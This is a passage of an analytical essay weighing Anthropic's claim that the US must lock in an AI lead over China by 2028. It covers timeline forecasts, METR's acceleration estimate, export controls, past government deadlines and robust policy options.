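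In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding traces that premise, Anthropic's "weeks, not years", to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where drone makers have shortened their development cycles to weeks. That is evidence about small drones under wartime rules, but not about armed forces in general. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario also assumes that China would put similar models to better use than the United States. Ding doubts this because Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, a close Chinese follower would be less dangerous than Anthropic fears.

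Graylin wants Washington to treat the competition as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. He thinks the United States is chasing superintelligence, the stag, by itself while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI into factories and hospitals. The comparison works for safety rules, which are worth more if both countries follow them, but it works badly for superintelligence because an American company might build that without China's help.

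### When might transformative AI arrive?

Current forecasts differ by more than two decades, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than the best human team without AI | Probably during 2027 |
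| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | By 2028 |
| LEAP expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade the State of AI forecast when the report never defines AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel wrote its definition first, so its date is easier to grade, but the panel answered before the year's most important new evidence appeared.

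That evidence came in November, when the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already been shortening its timelines. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

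Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts most of METR's findings but thinks people are concluding too much from them. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, but did not test whether better AI researchers soon lead to AI that excels at everything else. Excelling in other fields may require data from areas where feedback is slow or hard to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

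Past accuracy helps a little in choosing between these views. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. This is a reason to think 2050 is too late, though errors over 18 months are weak evidence of how many years to subtract from a 24-year forecast.

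AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record, with one of five settled forecasts correct. It covers the most publicized predictions, such as Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, so it measures how reliable bold claims are. Ding's complaint that people have been calling AGI "two years away" since 2017 is about the same kind of claim. Repeated premature predictions don't prove the latest one false, and METR's measurement is better evidence than the earlier predictions had.

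Anthropic's date seems possible, perhaps about as likely as not, but it is far from a consensus. METR's estimate is also relevant to the size of the lead. If American progress doubled and Chinese progress did not, Chinese developers would progress half as fast as American ones, and by the earlier calculation the lead would reach about 30 months without any new policy. However, Chinese companies can also use AI to speed up their research, and in December their best open-weight model was still only about three months behind.

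### Putting the remaining questions to Anthropic

Anthropic does not estimate how long its remedies would take to work. The closest precedent is the American rule of November 2026 on chips in foreign data centres, which gives existing operators until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. If the effect takes another year to show in Chinese models, which is a guess, the rule will begin to matter in early 2028. That is soon enough if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, but too late under the AI Futures Project's shortest timelines. An earlier deadline makes the claim sound more urgent, but fewer actions could take effect before it.

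Waiting to close loopholes lets more chips reach China, where they stay and run for years, whereas a government that withholds chips can still sell them later. This is the strongest argument for closing the loopholes promptly, and it doesn't depend on AGI arriving by any particular date.

Acting wrongly also does harm, some of it irreversible. Graylin and Ding both warn that controls push China to develop its own chip industry, and once Chinese companies stop depending on American suppliers, Washington can't easily regain its leverage over them. Ding adds that harsher controls would undermine cooperation on safety, including any future scheme that used features built into chips to verify an agreement. A public campaign to lock in a lead may also raise the risk of a preventive attack.

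Anthropic would benefit if governments believed its claim. Graylin reports that recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as leading American ones, so rules that limit their developers' access to chips protect Anthropic's prices. A crackdown on distillation would protect its products. The company has also filed to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay more if they expect it to produce transformative AI soon. Others have opposing interests. Chip companies lose sales under export controls, and Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

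These interests are reasons to look for independent evidence, which exists for only some of the premises. American prosecutors and journalists have documented the smuggling, and several outside groups have measured the compute gap. But the lead of 12 to 24 months is Anthropic's own projection, and "weeks, not years" holds for only a few military uses. There is therefore a sound case for enforcing the existing controls better, but only a weak one for treating 2028 as the deadline.

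### Multiplying the premises

An analyst can multiply the probabilities of a deadline claim's premises, just as with the steps towards a decisive lead. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028 | 0.5 |
| Tighter controls give the United States a lead of at least 12 months by then | 0.5 |
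| That lead brings a lasting military or political advantage | 0.4 |
| Starting two years later would forfeit the advantage | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

The 0.4 is the chance of a lasting advantage if transformative AI has arrived and the lead exists, which may be much higher than the overall chance. Multiplying unconditional estimates would therefore make the argument look weaker than it is. Critics can also make almost any conclusion look unlikely by adding premises, since ten premises at 0.7 each give less than 0.03. The list should include only premises that the conclusion needs.

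A result of 5% isn't enough to decide whether to act, because the action may be worthwhile for another reason. Tighter controls might keep chips out of Chinese weapons laboratories even if transformative AI never arrives. If this second reason has a 15% chance of justifying the policy, and the two reasons are independent, the chance that at least one justifies it is 1 − (0.95 × 0.85), or about 19%.

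High stakes can also justify acting on a small probability. At 5%, an action is worthwhile if its benefit would be more than 20 times its cost, and at 19% a little over five times is enough. But the same reasoning applies to possible harms, which people who appeal to high stakes often overlook. If the action also had a 5% chance of causing an equally large disaster, such as a war, the expected gain would disappear.

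### How earlier deadlines turned out

In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, said the armed forces should be "AI-ready" by 2025. That meant giving personnel basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The forces partly met the goal. Targeting software was far ahead of most other uses, but the Pentagon's chatbot site opened only in December 2025, and fewer than half of employees used AI in 2026.

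The Replicator programme, which produced hundreds of autonomous systems instead of thousands, had a more exact deadline. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks gave it 18 to 24 months, or until August 2025 at the latest.

Some of China's official targets are easier to check than others. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and to be the main global centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese developers later took 14 months to pass GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with having met the 2020 goal. China can fairly claim to have met the 2025 goal, because leading in "some" technologies is a modest requirement and its open-weight models were among the best in the world. It fell well short of its numerical target of meeting 70% of its own demand for chips by 2025.

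The People's Liberation Army also aimed to finish mechanising its forces by 2020, and its spokesman announced that it had basically done so. It has further goals for 2027, 2035 and mid-century. American officials say Xi Jinping has told the army to be able to take Taiwan by 2027. That would be an order to be ready by then, not a decision to attack that year, though people often quote the date as if it were.

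Nearly all of these dates were targets for completing work, and the work could still be finished after they passed. The United States missed the Replicator date and can still buy the drones. It was only partly AI-ready at the end of 2025, yet it ran the largest AI-assisted bombing campaign in history a few months later. Such dates help hold officials to account, but they are poor evidence that an opportunity expires. However, a warning can prompt the work that prevents the harm, so the absence of harm after a deadline does not prove that the warning was wrong.

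### Choices that hold up across timelines

A government that can't tell whether transformative AI will arrive in 2027 or 2050 can look for actions that make sense in both cases, such as repairing software flaws, protecting model weights from theft and making it easier to switch AI suppliers. These actions bring benefits now and larger ones if progress is fast.

RAND's Rideout strategy extends this idea to national security. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over winning the race. The country would make its AI industry harder to damage and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned review, this would involve a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures and an intelligence centre to watch rivals' AI programmes.

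The review's hardest objection is that if AI begins to improve itself very fast, a country that has merely protected itself could survive the transition and still end up too far behind to catch up. This is fair, but it applies mainly to a country that gives up developing AI, which Rideout does not ask the United States to do. The review's doubt that the strategy is cheap is better founded, since dispersing data centres and building spare capacity take money and engineers' time. Jackson (2026) partly answers this in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that what counts in the long run is a country's gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so resilience can be a competitive advantage.

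In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman propose planning for several futures at once. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or run into limits, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight possible worlds. The table shows how their advice on chip controls changes across the four worlds in which China is racing.

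| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is achievable | Tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them | Controls may buy time, but are useless if China has its own chips |
| AI runs into limits | Controls help, provided they don't hinder American sales abroad | Little benefit, and possibly some harm |

Anthropic's argument belongs in the top left. Graylin argues from the right-hand column and doubts that China is racing for superintelligence. They disagree largely about which world they are in. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose the most likely world as a base case, test each policy against it, and hedge against the worst worlds. They also note that policy can move a country from one world to another, which is what Anthropic hopes tighter controls would do.

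Reversible steps are worth taking earlier than irreversible ones, and the earlier example shows by how much. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 100 if it finishes before the event, but there is only a 60% chance that it is the right action, and another year of evidence would settle the question. Let C be its cost. Using the odds of finishing in time from the first table:

start in 2027: 0.6 × 63 − C, or about 38 − C

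wait until 2028: 0.6 × (50 − C) = 30 − 0.6C

Starting at once is better if the action costs less than 20. If the government could recover half the cost after discovering a mistake, that limit would double to 40. This favours measures that are easier to reverse, such as short licences instead of permanent bans, options to buy drones instead of full orders, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

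Some steps are too expensive or too dangerous to take early. A government can prepare for these by choosing a trigger, an observation that it will treat as the signal to act, and by putting the plan and the legal authority in place beforehand. For example, it might decide now to disperse military data centres once outside evaluators find that AI has tripled the speed of research at two companies. Officials are less likely to panic if they chose the threshold before the crisis, and less likely to put off acting if they have to explain why they ignored it.

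Anthropic already has a trigger of this kind in its safety policy. It applies when AI progress runs at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its share filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had probably met it already. People still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, even though it is numerical and the evaluators had unusually deep access. A trigger therefore also needs a named judge, preferably with no stake in the answer, and a deadline for the ruling.
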